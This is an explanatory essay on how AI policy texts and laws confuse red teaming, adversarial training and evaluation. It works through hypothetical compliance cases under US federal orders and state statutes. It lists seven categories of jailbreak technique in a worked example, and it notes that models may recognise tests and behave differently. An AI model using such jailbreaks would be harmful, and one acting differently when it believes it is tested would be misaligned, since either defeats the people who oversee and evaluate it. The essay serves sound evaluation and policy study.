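# Red teaming, adversarial training and evaluation: how AI policy texts mix the terms, and what then counts as compliance

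## What red teaming, adversarial training and evaluation each do

Red teaming, adversarial training and evaluation are three ways AI developers deal with the chance that a system will misbehave. Red teamers act as adversaries and look for ways to make the system fail. Evaluators measure what it can do, or how it behaves, under conditions they have set. Both produce information about the system, whereas adversarial training changes the system itself by training it on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

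Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies often use "red teaming", "adversarial training" and "evaluation" interchangeably. In a statute or a code of practice, the choice of term can determine what a company must do. A rule that calls for "testing" might cover anything from an overnight run of stored prompts to a month of attacks by outside specialists, but a company that only retrained its model would not have tested it.

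Specialists have not fully settled the vocabulary either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming in its glossary but not adversarial training or evaluation, though it uses both terms. Its chapters are clearer, and the one that covers defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse) lists adversarial training as something a developer can do while training a model and expert red teaming as something it can do while evaluating one.

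A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A developer has built a chatbot on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for help with serious crimes and now wants to know whether it does so reliably.

| | Model evaluation | Red teaming | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often, or how well, does the model do this under set conditions? | Can an adversary make it fail, and how? | Can we make these attacks stop working? |
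| Output | A score, a rate or a graded finding | A list of failures and the inputs that caused them | A new version of the model |
| Changes the model? | No | No | Yes |
| Cannot show | Behaviour outside the conditions of the test | How common failures are, or that none remain | Whether the training worked |

### Model evaluation

The developer begins with a benchmark, an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Its staff write 1,000 harmful requests, send each one to the model once, and have a grader mark every answer as a refusal or compliance. The model complies 20 times, a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%.

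The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. With a different 1,000 requests of the same sort, the staff might have counted 15 compliant answers, or 27. The interval does not account for grading errors, such as mistaking a useless answer for a dangerous one, or for how the chatbot would respond to other sorts of requests. If all 1,000 were blunt one-line questions in English, the 2% rate applies only to questions like those. The rate could be higher in other languages, since researchers have found that some chatbots are more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that are scarce in their training data.

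In exchange for this narrowness, the developer can compare models. It can send the same 1,000 requests to next month's version and see whether the rate has changed, and another laboratory can repeat the exercise on a rival's model. Benchmarks become less useful once most models score near the top, because the results no longer separate them. If the questions leak into training data, the scores make the model look better than it is. Models also increasingly recognise some tasks as tests, and may then behave differently from how they would with a real user.

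Evaluation is much broader than benchmarking, though. Evaluators also run trials that compare people attempting a task with the model's help to people attempting it without, and they study systems in ordinary use. In current usage, the word covers almost any systematic check of a model's abilities, weaknesses or likely effects. Red teaming is then one kind of evaluation, and Vassilev and colleagues treat it that way, alongside automated vulnerability scans and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). So "we evaluated the model" could mean either that a red team tested it or only that it was given the 1,000 requests.

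NIST cautions that current methods across this whole category may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve, and that a result describes the model only at the time of the test. New attacks appear, and developers keep training their models afterwards.

### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams to challenge its own planners' assumptions.

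Computer security also adopted red teaming. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent teams to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed red teaming among the security practices that AI researchers should explore and perhaps adopt. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

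Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming lost some of its original scope when it was adopted in AI. They think a red team should start before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, deployment and retirement. They see attacking a finished model with clever prompts as a small part of the job. The history of the term supports them, but people in AI mostly use it more narrowly, and a duty to red-team a model would be hard to read as a duty to question the business plan behind it. In the sense that matters for most AI policy, red teaming is an open-ended search, by people or software acting as adversaries, for ways to make a system fail.

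NIST's own definition of red teaming is looser about adversarial methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods" to find flaws in an AI system. Because of the word "often", an exercise in which nobody plays the adversary could still count as red teaming.

Back at the invented company, the developer gives ten testers two weeks with the chatbot. They agree on what counts as a failure, try an approach, read the answer, adjust, and write down whatever works. By the end they have seven kinds of jailbreak:

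- wrapping the request in a role-play
- writing it in a cipher such as Morse code
- translating it into a language that is rare in the training data
- splitting it into steps that each look harmless
- opening with made-up examples of the chatbot complying
- starting with innocent questions and escalating over several turns
- adding a machine-generated string of characters to the end

The benchmark could not have found any of these failures, because none were in its 1,000 requests. They are consistent with the 2% result, since the model refuses almost all plain requests but fails in at least seven ways when someone tries harder.

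Finding seven tricks does not establish how often the model gives harmful answers. Suppose the testers sent 4,000 messages and 300 of them drew a harmful answer. That is 7.5%, but the figure mostly reflects how the testers spent their time. They dropped ideas that failed and sent dozens of variations on ideas that worked, as good red teamers do, so their messages are not a representative sample. A less thorough team would have produced a different percentage from the same model. The number of tricks does not measure the model's weakness either, since another team might have found four or eleven, or counted the cipher and the rare language as one trick.

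Researchers have questioned whether red-team results are reproducible. The team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools can each change the results. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most testing is still in English and that many company red teamers have little background in law, ethics or the social sciences. A report that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the team had little time or limited access. But one working jailbreak is enough to refute the narrower claim that the model never gives the kind of help the jailbreak obtained.

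### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one way for the developer to fix the seven problems. Vassilev and colleagues credit the method to Goodfellow and colleagues, with further development by Madry and colleagues. It was developed in work on programs that classify images. Someone could alter a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person would see no difference, but the program would read it as a speed limit sign. To counter this, researchers generated such altered pictures during training, labeled them correctly and had the program learn from them.

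The standard way to write this down is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input, such as the picture of the stop sign, is x, and the correct answer, "stop sign", is y. The attacker's change to the picture is δ, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than some tiny amount. The model is f, and θ is its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so f_θ(x + δ) is the model's answer to the altered picture. The loss, L, is a number that grows as that answer gets further from y.

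"Max over δ in Δ" is the attacker's move, which is to choose the permitted change that does the most damage. E is the average of that worst-case damage over the training examples. "Min over θ" is the developer's move, which is to adjust the weights until the average is as small as possible. In practice, the training program searches for a damaging change to each example, updates the weights so that the model handles it, then searches again against the updated model.

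Adversarial training has an inner step that ordinary training lacks, which is a search for the version of an input that gives the highest loss. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot's loss on one harmful request is 0.1 when the request is in plain words, 0.4 inside a role-play and 2.3 in Morse code. Training on the plain version would change the model very little, because the loss is already low. Adversarial training would use the Morse code version.

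That example stretches the formula, because a language model takes in words and a tiny number cannot be added to a word. When engineers carry the idea over, x becomes a request and "x + δ" becomes the request after an attacker has disguised it. The correct answer y becomes the behaviour the developer wants, usually a refusal or a safe reply, and L penalises anything else. Δ, the set of permitted changes, is harder to carry over. A mathematician can define it exactly for images, but nobody can list every way of disguising a request in human language, let alone search the list for the worst one. The maximum in the formula therefore becomes the worst attack that the developer's people or programs have found, and the protection is only as good as their search. NIST makes a similar point about the original version, that stronger attacks during training produce a more resilient model.

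Vassilev and colleagues report that, for image classifiers, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. A chatbot trained this way can also start refusing harmless questions that resemble an attack.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the seven jailbreaks, sends them again, and all seven fail. The model now resists attackers who copy those jailbreaks from the internet. But this is only weak evidence that it would resist an eighth, because it has already learned the right responses to these seven. Some resistance may carry over to other kinds of attack. Training doesn't measure how much, so researchers hold some attacks back and try them on the finished model.

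Retraining also makes the earlier results out of date. The 2% figure and the red team's report both describe the old weights. If the developer releases the retrained model with the old figure, that figure doesn't describe the model people are using. The true rate may have fallen, or it may have barely changed, since the 20 compliant answers came from plain requests and the training dealt with disguised ones.

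The failures of other defences are a reason to insist on the second test. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how another broke thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each instead of reusing familiar ones. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training one of three approaches that have proved resilient, but they still want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

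The NIST report also cites a theoretical result that limits what training can guarantee. If a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack. An attacker still has to find that prompt, however. The report concludes that testing before release remains useful because it can raise the effort an attack requires beyond what many attackers will put in, but that organisations with a lot at stake may need other protections as well.

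### Where the activities overlap

Not all of the confusion in policy texts is carelessness. In a few places the activities do run into each other.

Automated red teaming can closely resemble a benchmark. A program, often a second language model, writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. Vassilev and colleagues describe one such attack, Crescendo, in which a conversation starts with harmless-looking messages and builds up to the forbidden request. It began as a manual technique and was later automated, with another language model writing the prompts. If a program of this kind has a fixed list of 200 harmful goals, a fixed number of tries and a fixed grader, it produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or goals that count as successes under the scoring rule. That rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. One could fairly call this exercise a benchmark.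 It still has one feature of red teaming, because the program adapts to the model it is testing, whereas a stored list of prompts is the same for every model. But it loses most of red teaming's open-endedness, since the program will not report a problem that nobody thought to put on the list.

Capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best so that a test does not understate its abilities, can look like an attack. Say the developer also wants to know whether the chatbot could help a novice break into a company's network, and the model refuses 45 of 50 hacking tasks. The low score might mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it declined to use it. To find out which, the evaluators may give the model better tools, test a copy that never had the refusal training, or use one of the seven jailbreaks. The red team's finding is that the jailbreak works, while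 the evaluators use the same jailbreak only to get past the refusals and report the model's score on the 50 tasks afterwards.

Adversarial training includes a search for attacks, and if a program does the searching, the inner step of the formula is effectively automated red teaming. A company could truthfully say that its model received millions of adversarial prompts during development. But the company used those prompts to change the model, and it has no test result for the finished version unless someone attacked that version too.

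### Four questions for a legal text

A rule might require developers to "carry out adversarial testing before release." Adversarial testing is any test that uses inputs or conditions chosen to cause failure. Red teaming is one form, and running a fixed set of attack prompts is another. A reader can ask four questions to work out what such a rule requires.

1. What are the exact words? Summaries swap terms freely, and "adversarial testing" can turn into "red teaming" or even "adversarial training" on its way from the official text to a compliance slide.

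2. Which terms do the drafters define? The imaginary rule contains no definition, so a company could choose among several activities that specialists would all accept as adversarial testing.

3. What is the least demanding reading, meaning the cheapest activity that a reasonable reading would accept as fulfilling the rule? Here the developer could save its seven jailbreaks as a fixed set, run them against the retrained model, record seven refusals and file the result. The job would take an afternoon and reveal almost nothing new.

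4. What do developers do in practice? Some go well beyond the minimum, for reasons that have little to do with the rule. The evidence is in their safety reports, the accounts they publish or file with regulators of a model's tests and of its safety mitigations. (A safety mitigation is a measure that lowers risk, such as refusal training or a filter on the model's answers, as opposed to a test that measures risk.)

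The third and fourth questions call for different kinds of evidence. The wording alone can show that a company could comply by doing only the afternoon's work. Showing that a company did so requires a record of what it ran, on which version of the model, and what it then told the regulator.

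## The American definition of AI red teaming and the laws that borrow it

American law gained a definition of AI red teaming in October 2023, less than three months after the DEF CON competition. The White House had co-hosted that event, and thousands of attendees signed up to test eight large language models from various companies. Attendees typed prompts to complete challenges set by the organisers, such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

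CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, questioned in a 2023 article whether prompting a chatbot should be called red teaming. A security red team tries to break into a network or a building the way a real attacker would. Some experts think prompting a chatbot is closer to stress-testing software. Prompting also leaves out AI systems that take no written instructions, and attacks that bypass the prompt, such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. Some companies' red teaming already went beyond prompting. Google's covered attempts to copy a model and to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger word. NVIDIA's included tabletop exercises that simulate a failure.

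CSET warned regulators that if they used "red-teaming" to mean AI testing in general, and did not define it, they would leave the requirement "wide open for interpretation". For example, a bank might use a model that calculates credit scores from figures about borrowers. Testers can't manipulate that model through conversation, as they might a chatbot. If a regulator told the bank to red-team it, the bank could hire people to submit falsified applications or check the model's error rate on last year's loans, and might call either one red teaming. CSET wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security, with red teaming as one phase of a longer testing process.

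### Executive Order 14110

Section 3(d) of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden issued on October 30, 2023, defines "AI red-teaming" in two sentences. Most of what they require, or don't require, depends on small words.

- "a structured testing effort": The work needs some kind of plan. The order sets no minimum length, team size or level of skill.
- "to find flaws and vulnerabilities": A vulnerability is usually a security problem, but a flaw can be anything wrong with the system. The examples in the second sentence include discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour and plain "limitations".
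- "in an AI system": The order defines this as any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI, so the bank's credit model would be included.
- "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI": Because of "often", both are optional. Nothing here calls for independence from the developer.
- "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods": This is the only mention of adversarial methods, and "most often" makes them optional too.

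A developer's own staff could therefore work through a checklist of known weaknesses, with nobody playing the attacker, and fit the definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* also reads the definition as extending beyond security and not necessarily requiring adversarial attacks. The definition's second sentence describes typical red teaming but does not state the minimum, and a company looking for the cheapest way to comply needs to do only the minimum. An official could fairly argue that the drafters had the typical case in mind and that a company departing from it should explain why.

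Companies had already promised to red-team their models in voluntary commitments to the White House that July. The order added a duty to report under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

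These developers had to tell the government about their training runs, their security measures and who held the model's weights. They also had to report how the model performed in red-team testing based on guidance that NIST was to write, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until that guidance existed, they had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

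- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread

The word "any" made the interim duty weak, because a company that had done no red teaming on self-replication had nothing to report on it. The wording alone does not show that any company used this gap. Companies also did not yet have to follow a common standard for their safety tests when the reporting began in January 2024, although they were committed to a set of categories, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Two companies could therefore have reported on the same four subjects after doing very different amounts of work.

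The order also mixes red teaming with scored evaluation. Elsewhere it treats them separately, with one instruction to NIST to launch work on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and another to write guidelines for red-teaming tests. The reporting clause, however, refers to a model's "performance" in red-team testing and gives "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of a safety measure. That wording fits a scored test better than an open-ended search for failures. A developer could improve a model's "performance" just by training it on the red team's attacks and rerunning them, as with the invented chatbot's seven jailbreaks.

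The order's reporting clause also did not specify whether the red team should attack a model with or without its safeguards. A model counted as dual-use even if users received it with safeguards that blocked the dangerous abilities. Attacking the model with safeguards gives information about the safeguards, while attacking it without them gives a better idea of what the model can do if they fail.

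President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal testing of new models. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the testing framework must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

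The documents NIST wrote under the order outlasted it. Section 4.1 had required the agency to produce a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST published the companion in July 2024 as AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile. Five months after the order was revoked, Texas enacted a law that refers to the profile by name.

### How NIST and CISA use the term

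NIST had a meaning for red teaming before US policy defined the term for AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that red teaming in NIST's security vocabulary centres on imitating an adversary's attacks against an organisation's defences.

AI 600-1 is much closer to the executive order. It describes AI red teaming as a structured exercise to probe a system for flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. The team may be made up of specialists, members of the public, both, or people working with AI tools. The profile presents red teaming, alongside field testing, as a way of collecting structured feedback from the public, a description that would not fit a simulated break-in. The definition in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also keeps the order's phrase "structured testing effort" and the word "often".

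NIST has also used the term for its own events. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol online, and 457 people did. They competed to produce as many bad outputs as possible from three language models in three settings. The settings were a meal planner, which they tried to push into giving harmful advice about food; a travel adviser, which they tried to lead into factual errors or nonsensical plans; and a film and television guide, which they tried to make reveal spoilers.

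The organisers chose participants for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. At a security conference that October, these participants attacked office software that four companies or other owners had submitted, and the organisers used the exercise to assess AI 600-1 as a framework for judging risks. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the popular lists of AI risks are too general to apply directly, because a red team needs to know the norms of the place where people will use the system. They also think in-house teams miss harms that users would have named. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which runs public exercises of this kind, so they have an interest in concluding that governments should hold more. Still, their objection to general lists matters for any statute that relies on a NIST document to define a good test.

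In November 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect American networks, described AI red teaming as a part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Validation checks whether a system is right for its intended use, and verification checks whether it meets its specification. CISA regards TEVV for AI as a branch of the testing that engineers already do on other software. Kennedy and colleagues also place red teaming within TEVV. Under this usage, a company that has only red-teamed its model has completed only part of TEVV. CSET had made much the same point a year earlier.

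### The Colorado defence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made NIST's usage part of a legal test. The bill covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required companies that built these systems (developers) and companies that used them (deployers) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general sued, they could raise an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability for a violation by proving certain facts.

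To use the defence, the company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged others to provide, an internal review process, or "adversarial testing or red teaming, as those terms are defined or used by" NIST. It also had to comply with a framework for managing AI risk. It could use the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the law's own requirements. The attorney general could also designate other frameworks.

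No company has been able to use this defence in court, for reasons explained later, but its wording shows what can happen when a statute borrows an agency's terms. Suppose the law had taken full effect and a Denver staffing company used a tool it had bought to rank job applicants. An analyst at the company writes 400 pairs of invented CVs. The two CVs in each pair are identical except that one applicant graduated twenty years earlier. The tool ranks the older applicant lower in 290 pairs, whereas an even-handed tool would do so in about 200.

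The company stops the tool from reading graduation dates and reconsiders everyone it turned down that year. The law gave deployers at most 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that a system had caused discrimination, and the company meets that deadline. The attorney general still sues over the applicants the company rejected before the fix.

The company has the burden of proof and first has to show that it found the violation through the test, so it needs dated records of the test plan, the 400 pairs, the version of the tool and the results. If a rejected applicant had complained a week earlier and the analyst only confirmed the complaint, the attorney general could argue that the complaint led to the discovery. The discovery would then count only if the company had encouraged people to send such feedback.

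Whether testing with 400 pairs of CVs counts as adversarial testing or red teaming depends on which NIST meaning is used. It is not red teaming under NIST's security meaning, since nobody imitated an attacker or tested the company's defences. It probably is under the glossary in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, because the analyst ran a structured test to find a flaw and the glossary makes adversarial methods optional. The company could also cite the 2024 pilot and argue that if getting a television guide to reveal spoilers is red teaming, the CV test is too. The statute helps the company, because a term "defined or used" by NIST can take its meaning from any of these sources.

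The attorney general could reasonably reply that on so loose a reading every planned test qualifies, and the words "adversarial" and "red" add nothing. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. A decent response is that the CV test differs from a routine count of the tool's errors because the analyst chose the pairs to expose a failure.

Yet the company could keep its defence even if it lost this argument, because an internal review process was enough by itself. On its least demanding reading, then, the Colorado clause required no red teaming. A company whose staff noticed the pattern in a spreadsheet would have had the same protection as one whose staff hired a team of attackers. NIST's shifting usage would mostly have mattered to a company whose test did not clearly count as "internal review", perhaps because outsiders ran it on their own initiative.

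The company would find it harder to prove to a court that it had complied and had cured the violation. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, so there is no pass mark, and the company would have to argue from its own records. It would also need to show compliance with the ISO standard, since the statute joined the two with "and". Reconsidering an applicant may not do much to cure the violation if someone else now has the job, and the clause does not specify how far back a cure must reach. The attorney general had the power to make rules about the defence and could have clarified some of this.

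### How the Colorado defence disappeared

The 2024 act was due to apply from February 1, 2026. The legislature twice failed to reform it, then postponed the date to June 30, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later and passed it in mid-May.

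The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the old provisions with a narrower law from January 1, 2027. The new law contains no affirmative defence of this kind and does not mention red teaming, adversarial testing or NIST. Deployers must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. After a bad outcome, they must explain the system's role, offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide a human review. Developers must pass on what they know about a system's limits and risks.

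If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company now has 60 days after receiving a notice to fix it, no matter how it was discovered. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the replacement weakened Colorado's law. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that it removes important safety and testing requirements. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that advises businesses, thinks the loss of the defences matters less than it seems, because companies with clearer duties need them less. Both points apply to the staffing company. It can work out more easily what notices to send, but this law no longer gives it a reason to write the 400 pairs of CVs. Its remaining reason is ordinary anti-discrimination law,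 which still applies to decisions that an automated system influences.

Draft rules of October 2026 kept the start date of January 1, 2027, but the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected in the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise does not bind anyone later. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI will file once the state has finished its rules.

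### The Texas defence

Texas has a similar defence, in force since January 1, 2026. The state enacted the law on June 22, 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025). Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The act does not define any of these three terms or refer to NIST for their meaning.

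The word "including" makes red teaming one example of testing, so a defendant in Texas does not have to prove that its test was adversarial. The test with 400 pairs of CVs would count, and so would a ten-minute check by one employee. *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas' New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarises this route to the defence as discovery through testing or "good faith audits", but the enrolled text of the defence does not mention audits or good faith.

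The label still matters in Texas, where it affects what a defendant must prove. A defendant can rely on testing without following any framework, but can also rely on an internal review process if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. An employee who notices a problem while reading a chatbot's logs has probably carried out an internal review, so the company must prove that it follows a framework. If the same employee finds the problem by typing three questions into the chatbot, the company can call it testing and skip that proof. A company with little documentation of its compliance therefore has a good reason to describe whatever it did as a test.

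The Texas clause also omits the word "cure". Colorado's defence covered companies that discovered and cured a violation, while the Texas defence covers defendants that discover one. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI system. For example, a receptionist at a Houston clinic might try the Spanish version of the chatbot that advises its patients and find that this notice is missing.

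The attorney general must give the clinic written notice 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the clinic fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. If the clinic does nothing, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed, and up to $40,000 a day while the violation continues. But on a literal reading, the defence protects the clinic even if it does nothing, because the receptionist found the problem by testing.

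A court might well reject that reading. The act calls for a broad construction that serves its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks. The elaborate 60-day procedure would also make little sense if a company could test, find a violation and leave it alone. This failure is possible under the wording but has not been documented.

The defence also matters less than it might seem, because most of the prohibitions that apply to private companies depend on intent, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact does not prove intent by itself. A test that shows a ranking tool marks down older applicants cannot easily show that anyone meant it to. The Denver company's 290 pairs would have been strong evidence under Colorado's 2024 law, but in Texas they might not establish a violation, in which case the company would not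 need the defence.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing that supports a defence | Adversarial testing or red teaming | None | Any testing |
| Source of the definition | NIST's definitions or usage | Not applicable | None given |
| Does internal review count? | Yes | Not applicable | Only with a risk framework |
| Is a cure part of the defence? | Yes | No defence, but usually 60 days to cure | No, but a separate 60 days to cure |
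| Risk framework needed after testing? | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforcement blocked, replacement enacted | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026 |

### Laws that start from the risk

Other American legislators have written duties for the largest AI developers that specify a harm but leave the choice of test mostly open. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, names adversarial testing in Article 55.

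California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, where the model contributed in one of several listed ways. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

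A developer in California can red-team the model, run benchmarks, hold trials with human volunteers or combine these, so long as it assesses the risk in the way its framework describes. It therefore gains nothing by arguing over whether its work was red teaming. The weakness is that the company writes the framework. Under the least demanding reading, a vague method and a generous threshold would be enough, provided that the company published both and kept to them. Outsiders can at least read and criticise the framework, unlike the confidential reports under the 2023 order. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that does not follow its own framework.

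New York's legislature went further in regulating testing methods when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to describe their testing procedure in detail and to keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. Such a rule is useful whatever the developer calls the testing, because an outsider can check what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that replaced much of its text with language modelled on California's. The act applies from January 1, 2027.

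Three proposals in Congress in late 2026 would leave more of the judgement to the government. "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared them in December 2026, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so testing that failed to convince officials could hold up a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see what tests a developer had run.

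## Voluntary commitments to red-team, and what companies reported

Before Executive Order 14110 defined red teaming, several AI developers had promised the White House they would red-team their models. Companies have since made related promises at an international summit and to the Trump administration. These promises carry no penalties of their own, so their wording is mainly useful for judging whether a company kept them.

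### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the clauses on testing.

The first commitment is to internal and external red teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The companies also promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. They would give significant attention to five subjects:

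- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- the model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The first commitment asks for more than the executive order's definition, which did not require anyone from outside the company to take part, but it still doesn't define red teaming or set a minimum amount of it. Under the sixth commitment, companies' public reports should include the results of "adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness ...".

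The red-teaming commitment applies only to models "within scope", which leaves a large gap. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. One of the first seven companies could have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still complied. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which would include its next flagship but not a smaller, cheaper model.

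### Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7 countries published their Hiroshima code of conduct on October 30, 2023, the same day as Biden's order. Under the code, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks, using a mix of internal and independent external tests. The code mentions red teaming only as an example of a testing method. A company could fairly claim to follow the code without any red teaming if it paid an outside laboratory to run benchmarks, ran some of its own and fixed the problems they revealed.

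Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The commitments list internal and external red teaming among good practices, but their central promise is that each company will publish a policy on how it will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of these policies, counted twelve companies that had published one. Outsiders can easily check whether a policy exists, but a company could publish an excellent plan and then test very little.

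### The hacking tests of August 2026

The Trump administration's voluntary framework of August 2026 provides for measuring how well a model can hack. It follows the June 2026 order on testing, which also set up a benchmarking process, according to DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026). Officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. They want to learn whether it can find and exploit software flaws or carry out a break-in that takes several steps.

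Here the model carries out the attacks, and officials measure how far it gets. These tests are easy to confuse with red teaming, where the model is the target.

As in any capability test, refusals could hide what a model can do. In May, NIST (2026) described separate testing agreements under which developers frequently give its AI testing centre, CAISI, versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

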